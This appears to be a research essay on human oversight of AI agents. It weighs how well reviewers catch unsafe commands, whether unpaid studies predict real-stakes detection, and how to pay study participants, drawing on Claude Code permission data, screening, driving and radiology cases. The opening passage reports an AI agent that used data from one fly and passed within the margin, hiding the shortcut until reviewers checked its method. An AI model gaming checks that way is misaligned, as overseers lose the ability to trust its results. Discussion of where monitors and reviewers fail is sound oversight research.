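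In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used data from only one fly. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent initially seemed to have succeeded. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent reached its answer.

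Another error arose because Python numbers the first item in a list zero, while MATLAB numbers it one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lead researcher could quickly catch some other errors by checking whether the two lines on his graph alternated, as a walking fly's left and right legs do. This check would not reveal a shift of one frame, because the graph would still look plausible.

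These scientists had a professional interest in getting the evaluation right, but a bad run had little consequence for them because no live experiment depended on it. They also had more time than someone who has to approve each action as it happens. Passi and Singh don't report how many errors the team missed or compare the team with people who cared less. The cases do show that even a motivated reviewer needs to see more than averages, since someone who saw only the fly averages could have found nothing wrong with them even with her career at stake.

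Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In the checking inequality, such a person has a large *L* but a very small *d*, so threatening her with more blame would achieve little. Passi and Singh recommend that employers give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, along with responsibility.

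### Covert tests of airport screeners

Lives depend on airport screeners' decisions, but in tests described by Fortune (2015), undercover teams got weapons or fake explosives past the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News first reported the figure, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*.

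The 4% detection rate is even lower than that of Anthropic's testers, but it measures the whole checkpoint rather than the officers alone. The inspector general whose office ran covert tests that year blamed technology and procedures as well as human error (Roth (2015), in *TSA*). He told Congress that his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing". An officer can't see a weapon that the scanner doesn't show, whatever she stands to lose. It is harder to blame the equipment for one failure, in which a tester set off a metal detector and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

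The public evidence is also incomplete. The government classified the detailed results, so Roth could not give a failure rate. He described tests at eight airports by auditors with no special training, while the press described specialist teams at dozens of airports, so the two accounts may refer to different tests. Neither gives a false alarm rate, so the screeners' sensitivity is unknown.

The failures had consequences, at least for the TSA's leadership. The department reassigned the agency's acting head as soon as the story broke, and Roth described changes to leadership, training and policy. Two years later, a summary from the same inspector general's office, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), still identified weaknesses in both screeners' performance and their equipment. A source told ABC News that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark"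 (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). This doesn't necessarily mean that screening had improved since 2015, because the tests may have differed in difficulty. In testimony to Congress, DHS OIG (2019) again called the problems persistent.

A screener has almost no chance of encountering a real bomb. Roth put the number of passengers at more than 1.8 million a day. Even if one of them carried a bomb every day, a screener who checked 1,000 people per shift would expect to encounter one about every 1,800 shifts, or roughly every seven years. Real attempts are far rarer. The tests show that enormous stakes don't guarantee a high detection rate. They can't show how much the stakes helped, because no comparable group of screeners worked without them.

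### A safety driver who looked away

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records the human overseer's attention in unusual detail. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene in such an emergency.

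While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before impact. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking or steering in time.

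The operator seems to have had enough at stake and to have known what to do. She was in the car, a mistake could kill a stranger, and she could be fired for using a phone while driving. Her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and she told investigators that she encountered them routinely. She mainly needed to watch the road to see this one.

However, her experience gave her little reason to expect a crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. If a crash like this happens once in 50,000 trips, someone who makes 73 trips has about a 1 in 700 chance of experiencing one. The NTSB attributes her inattention to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely than they should, especially when it rarely fails.

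Operators also faced little threat of dismissal. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It had 254 operators in Tempe alone. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

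This is one case, which came to investigators' attention because someone died. We can't infer from it how often operators looked away without an accident, or how many accidents they prevented by watching. We also can't separate the effect of weak supervision from that of working alone, because Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. That left one person to do both jobs, with nobody beside her to notice the phone.

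### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

A study of breast screening comes closest to directly testing whether people do better when their decisions count. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist reread images they had read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read there. The researchers compared the laboratory decisions about whether to call women back for more tests with the original clinical decisions on the same images.

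On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (*P* = 0.035), and their results varied significantly less from person to person (*P* < 0.01). These *P* values don't measure how large the differences were. The better performance in the clinic fits the idea that studies without real consequences underestimate how well people perform. The smaller variation matches Camerer and Hogarth's finding that payment often makes performance more consistent.

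But the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than its stakes. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. They also describe an earlier study in which readers detected more cancers in the clinic, where they had ultrasound and magnified images that the test lacked. Either advantage could improve decisions even if the readers took no extra care.

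Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. They had 10 expert readers in Australia each reread, under test conditions, about 200 examinations that the reader had previously reported. Overall accuracy was higher in the tests than in the clinic, the opposite of the earlier result. In four of 15 comparisons between a reader's clinical and test performance, the reader did significantly better in the test, and in none did the reader do significantly worse. Detection rates also seemed higher in the tests, but those differences could be due to chance.

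The way Soh and colleagues chose the images may explain their result. They aimed for each set to contain ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. Such a set has a clinical detection rate of 50% by design, but the readers normally caught far more than half of the cancers that the service found, and misses were so rare that five of the sets had fewer than ten. On a second reading, the readers would be expected to catch some of the cancers they had missed and miss a smaller number of those they had caught, even if they were no more careful. Any study that selects images by clinical outcome has this problem. A set with mostly caught cancers would make readers appear to do better in the clinic instead.

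Familiar surroundings alone don't seem to affect performance much. *Radiologist Self-training* reports 562 readings of practice mammogram sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own clinics. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two settings. No patient was waiting for a result in either, so if radiologists do make better decisions in clinical work, the location is probably not the reason.

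Gur and colleagues' result therefore gives reason to suspect that laboratory studies understate what professionals can do, but it doesn't measure how much stakes help. Clinical stakes also encourage caution about false alarms. Australian standards suggest that readers call back no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Soh and colleagues considered whether this had made readers demand stronger evidence before calling women back in the clinic. If it had, false alarms should have increased in the tests, where the standard did not apply, but they didn't.

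### Stakes that exist and stakes people feel

An overseer acts on the danger she expects, which may be much smaller than the actual danger. For each of these jobs, the table shows what harm missing a problem would cause and how the overseer would find out she had missed it.

| Overseer | Possible loss | Who bears most of it | When the overseer would learn of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code user | Deleted or leaked data | The user, an employer or customers | Often soon after a deletion, perhaps never after a leak |
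| Biologist | An invalid finding | Scientists who rely on it | When someone reviews the method, if anyone does |
| Airport screener | An attack on a flight | Passengers and crew | Probably within hours |
| Safety driver | A fatal crash | Other road users and the driver | Within seconds |
| Radiologist | A late diagnosis | The patient | Soon if another reader catches it, otherwise perhaps years later |

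Delay and distance from the harm can't explain every failure. The safety driver watched television even though she would learn of a mistake immediately and might be hurt by it. Some Claude Code users turn off permission prompts even though the work they would lose is their own. In both cases harm is rare, but checking takes constant effort from the overseer.

Rare harm is more visible in breast screening than in security screening. The median reader among the 10 in Soh and colleagues' study examines 6,000 women a year. About seven in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so that reader would see about 42 cancers a year. Two people also read each examination independently, so if one misses a cancer that the other catches, the miss can come to light long before the patient has symptoms. A security screener almost never sees a bomb and has no such regular reminder, unless someone tells her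 when she has failed a covert test.

Uber changed its supervision in a similar way after the crash. It put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system immediately alerts the operator in the car and sends a report to the supervisor. A driver who picks up her phone now faces a small but almost certain consequence within seconds, as well as the remote possibility of killing someone. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the failures of supervision, but it did not measure whether drivers watched the road more.

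## How far do results from unpaid oversight studies carry over?

Higher stakes don't give people skill or information, so results from an unpaid study carry over best when participants missed unsafe actions because they lacked one or the other. Results carry over worst when participants could have spotted the danger but didn't look. To judge a study, a reader has to work out why its participants missed unsafe actions, and how their situation differed from real work apart from the stakes.

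### What held the overseer back?

When reviewers miss unsafe AI actions, the main possible causes are too little effort, too little skill, fading attention, missing information and a habit of trusting the AI system. A study's own data often help to tell these causes apart.

If participants weren't trying hard enough, those who spent longer should have caught more unsafe actions, although people also spend longer once they have found something to fix. If they lacked skill, they will have missed the danger despite working hard, and experienced participants will have done better. If their attention faded, their detection rate will have fallen during the session even though the task got no harder. If they lacked information, even experts will miss the danger until they are shown more. Habitual trust in the AI system is hard to distinguish from low effort, but high confidence in wrong answers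 suggests trust. People who are sure the system is right see no reason to check it, so real stakes help only if they make those people doubt it.

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues is detailed enough for a rough estimate of what extra effort could achieve. Participants resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%) and went beyond the compulsory check in 65. Assuming all 28 successes came from those 65 cases, the overall success rate would rise to 43% if higher stakes led to extra checking in the other six and they did equally well. Participants examined a relevant risk in 40 cases. If they had done so in all 71, with the same success rate as in those 40, the overall success rate would be 70%.

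Checking the right thing would therefore add about 31 percentage points, compared with about four from more checking. Stakes might help people check the right thing by making them think longer about what could go wrong. But with a month's income at stake, the students in Nairobi thought longer and mostly failed to work out methods they didn't already know. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that users need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

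### Five oversight tasks

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee software agents in at least four ways. They set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it while it runs and review its output. The table covers five common tasks and marks each point "direct" if researchers observed it in people working with an AI system on that kind of task, or "inference" if it rests on experiments with other tasks.

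| Task | Main limit on the overseer | Expected response to higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving single commands | Habit of approving, and little reward for reading each command (partly direct) | Moderate gain if the command itself reveals the danger, probably with more safe commands blocked (inference) |
| Reviewing a plan | Thinking of what could go wrong (inference) | Moderate gain for reviewers who know the system (inference) |
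| Reviewing code | Choosing a test that would expose the defect (direct) | Small gain without training or better tests (inference) |
| Watching a live feed | Staying attentive (inference, apart from one well-documented crash) | Large gain while the overseer expects danger soon, fading if none comes (inference) |
| Judging an AI's explanation | Trust, and whether the explanation exposes the mistake (direct) | Clear gain if mistakes are easy to check, small gain otherwise (direct, but for advice and not actions) |

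Only the bottom row has direct evidence about stakes. It comes from the maze, film and reasoning experiments, in which participants lost very little if they gave a wrong answer.

The limit for single commands is only partly established. Anthropic's test suggests that the limit is habit, but it doesn't show how many testers could recognise the danger at all. The entry for plans relies on the accounting experiment in which payment helped people recall checks more than it helped them recognise those on a list. The entry for live feeds relies mostly on ten-minute tasks with photographs of cities and mountains, so it is the least certain for someone who watches an agent all day.

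Dhanorkar reports that developers find agent-written code hard to review and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. A developer with more to lose might rerun the tests, which would reassure her without revealing any errors they don't cover.

The table leaves out limits that people set in advance, and stakes could matter more for these than for any single click. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes writing a rule that stops an agent from deleting databases. At $60 an hour, the rule costs $10, or one cent per action if it covers 1,000 actions. If one action in a thousand is unsafe and the rule stops 80% of unsafe actions, writing it pays off once the possible loss exceeds $12.50. In the earlier example, reading each command paid off only when the possible loss exceeded $625.

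Real stakes don't always lead people to write protective rules, though. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of those rules in effect allowed any command. Such rules are appealing for the same reason, since ten minutes' work can also prevent hundreds of interruptions.

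### Which way is the study biased?

Without stakes, participants have less reason to be careful, so an unpaid study may understate what overseers catch at work. But participants in a typical study also know that someone is watching, work for only an hour or so, and see far more unsafe actions than they would in practice, all of which raise the detection rate.

Economists have argued about such differences for two decades, mostly over experiments on generosity. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, describe a person who cares about both money and doing the right thing. Her satisfaction from an action *a* is

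*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

*W* is the value of the money she ends up with and *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. *M* depends on the stakes *v*, social norms *n* and scrutiny *s*, which is how closely others examine what she does. More scrutiny makes her behave better, so laboratory results will tend to overstate good behaviour. In these games generosity costs money, and Levitt and List expect people to become less generous as the stakes rise. That prediction doesn't apply to an overseer protecting her own database, because she has both a financial and a moral reason to check, and only the effort of checking discourages her.

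Scrutiny can have a large effect on behavior. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 people (46%) gave a stranger at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16%) did so when the experimenter couldn't link choices to individuals. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) cites a field experiment by Yoeli and colleagues in which making decisions visible to others tripled participation in a scheme for the common good, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment.

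Scrutiny probably affects oversight less than it affects generosity, because noticing a flaw is only partly a choice. If the effect were as strong, an unpaid participant who knows that someone is watching might be more careful than an unwatched developer with something to lose. Being watched can make someone read a command, and perhaps block it when in doubt, but it doesn't give her the knowledge to understand what the command does. Scrutiny should therefore inflate results most on tasks where effort is the main limit, which are also the tasks where the lack of stakes lowers them most.

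Short sessions can hide a loss of enthusiasm. Levitt and List describe a field experiment by Gneezy and List in which workers who received a "gift" from their employer worked considerably harder than others for the first few hours, but not after that. In Anthropic's test, detection was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If half of the dangerous commands at work came early and half after 50 prompts, average detection would be 11% at those rates, somewhat below the published 13.6%.

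The proportion of actions that are unsafe may matter even more. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, seven of the 18 actions were overreach. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an overseer with a sensitivity of 1.8, roughly that of Yan's participants, does best at that proportion by blocking an action once the evidence is 1.6 times as probable for an unsafe action as for a safe one. She then catches 74% of unsafe actions. If only one action in a hundred is unsafe, her best threshold rises to 99 times and she catches about 5%, even though she can tell safe from unsafe actions just as well.

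Real stakes could offset this. If a miss were 63 times as bad for her as a false alarm, the threshold would fall back to 1.6 and she would again catch 74%. Yan's study could therefore overstate or understate detection at work, depending partly on whether unsafe actions become rarer by a larger factor than misses become worse for the person checking. People adjust their thresholds by less than the formula gives, so detection rates probably shift less in both directions.

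The choice of participants can also bias a study. Slonim and colleagues, whose work Al-Ubaydli and List summarise, compared economics students who came to a laboratory experiment with the larger class invited to it. Students with low incomes, free time, intellectual curiosity or a habit of volunteering were overrepresented by more than two to one among those who came. Curious volunteers may check more carefully than the average user. But Levitt and List point out that laboratory participants usually have less experience with their task than people outside the laboratory and can't ask a friend or an expert for advice. A developer at work, for example, can show a strange command to a colleague.

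### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, who had reviewed the payment experiments with Hogarth, defended laboratory experiments. In a passage that Al-Ubaydli and List quote, he argues that researchers can change every artificial feature of a laboratory experiment to match a particular setting except observation, which US rules on research with human participants require. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise two more of his arguments. He sees no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a specific setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also thinks that results must carry over when they are meant to guide policy, but needn't when the aim is to understand general principles.

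Part of the dispute concerns List's experiment with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. At a card show, where they didn't know anyone was studying them, the link between price and quality largely disappeared unless the dealer had a reputation to protect. Camerer reanalysed part of the data with other statistical tests and found that some results were weaker. Al-Ubaydli and List object that he discarded most of the observations. Both sides accept that dealers gave lower quality for the same prices at the show.

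Another experiment gives Camerer some support. Stoop and colleagues found that recreational fishermen cooperated far less in a fishing task than people usually do in the laboratory version of the same game. They traced the difference to the task itself, after ruling out the participants and the laboratory setting. A laboratory study with a realistic task might therefore have predicted the fishermen's behaviour well.

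In oversight research, Camerer's reply best answers the complaints about session length and prevalence, since researchers can run longer sessions with fewer unsafe actions. It is weaker on scrutiny and self-selection. Camerer suggested paying people more for turning up, or recruiting groups in which nearly everyone agrees to take part, but Al-Ubaydli and List think such remedies would often be ineffective. Camerer's distinction between policy and principle is also useful. Researchers can test a general principle, such as "approval becomes a habit", in a laboratory. But someone choosing a default setting for particular people at work needs a claim like "users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands" to be roughly right for those people.

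*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues that laboratory and field experiments are complements that estimate different quantities, and that economists wrongly report them as competing measurements of the same one. On this view, the detection rates of paid testers and of developers at work can differ widely and both be correct. The testers' rate is still useful for predicting the developers' rate if, as Levitt and List (2007) put it, we know the direction and plausible size of the bias.

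### What would stakes do to a 13.6% detection rate?

No one has repeated Anthropic's test with real stakes, but the experiments on wrong advice allow a rough illustration. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%, or by factors of 1.7, 1.5 and 2. If stakes raised the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers by a factor of 1.5 to 2, it would reach about 20% to 27%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, about 6.5 times the testers' original rate.

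Multiplying percentages can produce impossible results above 100%, so the calculation is worth repeating with the odds of catching a command. The table also shows calculations using the results of two other experiments.

| Source of the effect | Change with stakes | Factor applied to the odds | Detection rate, starting from 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, smallest effect | 11% to 16% correct | 1.5 | 20% |
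| Marcoccia and colleagues, largest effect | 7% to 14% correct | 2.2 | 25% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted for 50 cents than for 1 cent | 2.5 | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave | 20% to 42% of wrong advice rejected, with feedback | 2.9 | 31% |

Even the top of the range that Vasconcelos and colleagues report would give only about 40%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because an effect found with films, mazes and puzzles may not carry over to shell commands.

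The experiments' estimates of how much stakes matter could be too low. Many people couldn't have named the colour of a cartoon turtle for any reward, but a professional tester who reads a command that deletes everything may well understand it. If most testers approved the command without reading it, a serious stake could multiply detection several times by getting them to read it. The stakes in the experiments were also tiny compared with the loss of a company's database.

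These estimates could equally be too high. Participants could gain by distrusting all of the film advice, whereas a developer who distrusts every command can't get any work done. In two of the three film experiments, every question came with a reminder of the stakes. A developer gets no such reminder when a dangerous command appears among dozens of harmless ones, often close to a deadline.

The classifier's 89% also depends on its test. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't describe real use. It also gives no false alarm rate for the classifier in the comparison with testers. At Gusto, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but the announcement leaves out how many of those actions were safe.

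A person could also serve as a second check on the classifier. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers caught only six of these (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Adding the testers' decisions would raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If real stakes doubled the number of the classifier's misses that testers caught, the rate would reach 90.1%. A person adds little if she misses the same commands as the classifier, and stakes may not change which commands she finds difficult.

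### When the better interface stays better

Many oversight studies compare two ways of presenting an agent's work, and such a comparison can survive a change of stakes even if both detection rates move. Kessler and Vesterlund explain why with a general equation:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ)

Suppose an unpaid study tests how a factor such as the interface affects an outcome such as the detection rate. The size of the interface's effect carries over only if it doesn't depend on the other factors that affect detection, including stakes. The direction carries over as long as those factors don't change which of the two interfaces does better. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most laboratory experiments aim to establish a direction, and that both sides of the debate about such experiments largely agree that directions carry over.

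In the film experiments, people without AI answered more questions correctly than people with it, whether or not money was at stake, but the gap was smaller with money. When advice came on request and every question carried a reminder, the gap was 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 11 points when money was. With automatic advice, it fell from 20 points to 13. Marcoccia and colleagues found that both reductions were statistically significant. Someone relying on the unpaid groups alone would have been right that the advice did harm, but would have overestimated the harm to people with money at stake.

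Higher stakes can reverse which of two interfaces works better if one takes more effort to use. Suppose one action in a hundred is unsafe. A short summary takes five seconds to read and reveals 40% of the unsafe actions, while a full log takes a minute and reveals 90%. For an overseer who values her time at $60 an hour, the summary is worth reading if a miss would cost her more than about $21, and the log if a miss would cost her more than about $111. If a miss would cost her $50, she reads the summary but ignores the log, so she catches more with the summary. If it would cost her $500, she reads whichever she is given, and catches 90% with the log but only 40% with the summary. An unpaid study could therefore favour the summary even if the log works better when overseers have more to lose.

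Vasconcelos and colleagues provide some evidence for this mechanism. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, and participants gave up some of their reward for an AI system with clearer explanations. They evidently wanted to avoid the effort of reading an explanation, but a large enough stake could make that effort worthwhile.

In economics, rankings have reversed between the laboratory and the field for similar reasons. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. Laboratory studies found that sealed-bid auctions earned sellers more than Dutch auctions did, and a field study found the opposite. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in a laboratory by changing the speed of the clock. In the earlier laboratory auctions, the price fell by around 1% or 2% a second, compared with about 5% a day in the field. Bidders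 who have to keep watching a slow auction may accept a higher price to end it sooner. The pace at which an agent asks for approval could likewise change which interface works best.

Kessler and Vesterlund's other reversal involves charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid, even the losers. These raised the most money in the laboratory, where everyone had to take part, but did worse in the field, where people could opt out. Overseers can often opt out too, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. Suppose one interface catches 60% of unsafe actions but annoys half its users into switching it off, while another catches 40% and only a tenth of its users switch it off. If nothing else protects the people who switch off, the first catches 30% overall and the second 36%, but the first would look better in a study that kept prompts on for everyone.

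A small difference between interfaces may not hold up in another study, even if the stakes are the same. List cites work by Holzmeister and colleagues, who found that standard errors roughly doubled after accounting for variation in populations, study designs and methods of analysis. If one interface beats another by ten percentage points with a standard error of four, chance is unlikely to explain the difference within that study. But if the standard error doubles to eight, a different but equally reasonable study could easily show no difference, or show the other interface ahead.

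## How should a test of oversight pay its participants?

To find out how much stakes matter, a researcher has to vary them and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to assign participants at random to flat pay, an ordinary bonus of a few dollars, or a bonus large enough to make a real difference to their monthly income. Comparing the three groups shows how much detection changes from each level of pay to the next.

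### Why two levels of pay are too few

A study that tests only two levels of pay can miss the level at which behaviour changes. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, paid 9,861 online workers $1 each to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different arrangements. Workers who also earned a tenth of a cent per 100 points scored 24% higher than those who earned nothing extra. One cent per 100 points raised scores by 33%, and ten cents added only another 7%. More than half of the total increase came from the smallest of these rates.

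Enke and colleagues found the reverse for the time students in Nairobi spent on reasoning problems. Students spent almost exactly as long with a $1.30 bonus as with none, and about 40% longer with a $130 bonus. A study comparing flat pay with a small bonus would therefore have found most of the effect on key presses but almost none of the effect on thinking time, and nobody knows which pattern oversight follows.

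Enke and colleagues' three pay levels are a good model for an oversight study, but such a study needs a separate group for each level. Their students all answered the unpaid questions first, and in an oversight study, a participant who has already come across an unsafe action will be on guard for the next one.

All of the groups, including the one on flat pay, also need the same job description and the same definition of an unsafe action. People offered a bonus for catching unsafe actions learn that there are some to catch, and that information may help more than the money. The freelance programmers described earlier stored passwords far more securely when the client asked them to. With these instructions, the flat-pay group will no longer resemble Anthropic's testers, who didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. A fourth group, with flat pay and no mention of unsafe actions,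 would show how much the instructions help by themselves.

### A bonus that rewards refusal

A poorly designed payment rule can make it profitable to approve or block actions without reading them. Suppose each participant reviews 100 actions, of which five are unsafe. One participant approves everything and another blocks everything. A third checks every action, catches four of the five unsafe ones and wrongly blocks five of the 95 safe ones. The table shows what each would earn on top of base pay.

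| Payment rule | Approves everything | Blocks everything | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per catch | $0 | $10 | $8 |
| 10 cents per correct decision | $9.50 | $0.50 | $9.40 |
| $2 per catch, minus 20 cents per false alarm | $0 | −$9 | $7 |
| The same, minus 3 cents per check | $0 | −$9 | $4 |

If only catches earn money, participants earn the most by blocking everything, and a researcher who looked only at detection rates would conclude that the bonus had worked perfectly. Paying for every correct decision makes approving everything the best strategy, because 95 of the 100 actions are safe. Only the rules that charge for false alarms favour careful participants, and the charge can be small. With $2 per catch, a charge above about 2.2 cents per false alarm makes careful checking more profitable than blocking everything.

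Under the threshold formula given earlier, the ratio of the two amounts also affects how suspicious a participant should be. In the third row, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If the researcher raised the reward for a catch to $200 but left the charge for a false alarm at 20 cents, participants would have good reason to block almost anything, and detection would rise even if nobody read more carefully. For the very large bonus, the researcher should therefore multiply both amounts by 100, to $200 and $20.

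Payment should depend on whether the participant's decision was right, not on which button they pressed. Holstein and colleagues paid a fixed bonus for solving problems unaided, which led people to turn down good advice and then give the same answer themselves. Kaur and colleagues discuss a related problem in a trip-planning study that paid £0.20 for each accurate answer. Paying extra for right answers when the AI system was wrong would have discouraged blind reliance. But the study set out to measure how far people rely on AI, and the extra payment would have changed that.

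### Rewards, losses and the price of time

A researcher can reward catches or penalise misses without changing what anyone earns. With five unsafe actions, starting at zero and gaining $2 per catch pays the same as starting with $10 and losing $2 per miss. The second version might motivate people more if they are averse to losses. DellaVigna and Pope tested this with a bonus that workers would lose if they fell short of a target. Those workers worked somewhat harder than people who could gain the same bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

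Kaur and colleagues warn that heavy penalties may discourage people from taking part. This could bias the results as well as shrink the sample. If nervous participants leave when they hear about the penalties, those who remain may be more confident or more skilled than the people on flat pay. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing all the possible payments before anyone agrees to take part and assigning the groups afterwards. They should also report how many people left each group. Rewards are the safer default, since there is little evidence that losses work better.

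Checking must also take time that participants would rather use for something else. If they have to stay in a laboratory for an hour whatever they do, reading a command carefully takes only effort, and they may even welcome the distraction, whereas a developer who reads the same command delays her own work. Holstein and colleagues' time limit created this kind of tradeoff, because time spent on one photograph was no longer available for the others. Letting participants leave as soon as they finish has a similar effect, and it resembles real work more closely because a reviewer who hurries gains free time.

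A direct charge, as in the last row of the table, is easier to measure. At 3 cents per check the careful participant still earns the most, but at 10 cents she would lose $3 and would do better to approve everything. That would be realistic for some workplaces, where checking isn't worth the reviewer's time. The charge should stay the same in all the bonus groups, because it represents the value of the reviewer's time, which doesn't rise with the stakes. The flat-pay group also needs a reason to save time, or its members will be freer to check than everyone else. A countdown or the chance to finish early gives every group the same reason without changing anyone's pay.

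### Paying for every decision or for one

Experimenters often pay for one randomly chosen decision and multiply the amount to make up for the lower chance that any given decision counts. In a 2016 review, Gneezy, Gary Charness and Brianna Halladay explain that this practice can help avoid wealth effects, hedging and bankruptcy. A wealth effect arises when someone who has already earned plenty stops caring about earning more. Hedging means spreading one's bets, for example by blocking one doubtful action and approving a similar one to be sure of some money. Bankruptcy is a risk when wrong decisions cost money, because a participant who has lost everything has no further reason to be careful.

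In the example above, paying for one randomly drawn decision out of 100 would raise the reward for a catch from $2 to $200 and the penalty for a false alarm from 20 cents to $20. The careful participant would still earn $7 on average, and a starting sum of $20 would cover any possible loss. But the drawn decision would concern an unsafe action only one time in 20, so most participants' pay would not depend on whether they had caught anything dangerous.

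People may also work less hard for a chance of money than for a guaranteed payment worth the same on average. DellaVigna and Pope offered some workers a 1% chance of an extra dollar for every 100 points they scored, and others a 50% chance of two cents. Each offer was worth an average of one cent per 100 points. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What motivates effort?* (2018), these offers raised scores by 24% to 29%, compared with 33% for a guaranteed cent.

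When unsafe actions are rare, it is probably better to pay for every decision and reveal the total only at the end. Hiding the total keeps participants from relaxing when they are ahead or giving up when they are behind. The drawback is that a very large bonus becomes expensive. At $200 per catch, 192 people who each caught one of the five unsafe actions would earn $38,400 in total. Paying one randomly chosen person in ten would cut this to about $3,800, but each catch would then be worth only $20 on average. A study that does this should describe the stake as a one-in-ten chance of $200 per catch, not as a $200 bonus.

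### Asking people how suspicious they are

A study may also ask participants how likely they think it is that an action is unsafe. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for such answers that gives people the best expected reward when they answer honestly. Suppose a participant believes the probability is *p* and reports *x*. Under the binarized scoring rule, a popular version, she wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the action is unsafe and 1 − *x*² if it is safe. Her overall chance of winning is

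*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²).

Her chance of winning is highest when *x* = *p*, and any other answer lowers it by (*x* − *p*)². Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, the rule should work even for people who dislike risk.

Explaining the payment rule can make answers less honest. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) asked students to state the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake. The students had been told the odds, so the right answer was to repeat them. When the odds were 80%, answering 70% instead lowered their chance of winning the prize only from 84% to 83%.

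One group of students saw how each answer would affect their chances of winning a prize, and 41.5% of their answers were wrong. A second group was told only that honest answers gave them the best chance and that they could ask for the details, and 21.7% of their answers were wrong. Students who saw the details tended to shift their answers towards 50%. One noticed that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the errors to 32.5%, still more than in the group without the details.

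The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment on competition between men and women. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, when participants were not given details of the scoring rule, but the gap disappeared when they were. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of such tests, the same three economists conclude that the most popular payments for stated beliefs discourage honest answers.

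Oversight studies may be especially vulnerable because unsafe actions are rare. An overseer who thinks an action has a 1% chance of being unsafe but reports 10% lowers her chance of winning by only 0.8 percentage points, or about 6.5 cents of an $8 prize. Her answer makes her look ten times as suspicious as she is. (Danz and colleagues tested odds between 20% and 80%, so the size of the distortion at 1% is unknown.)

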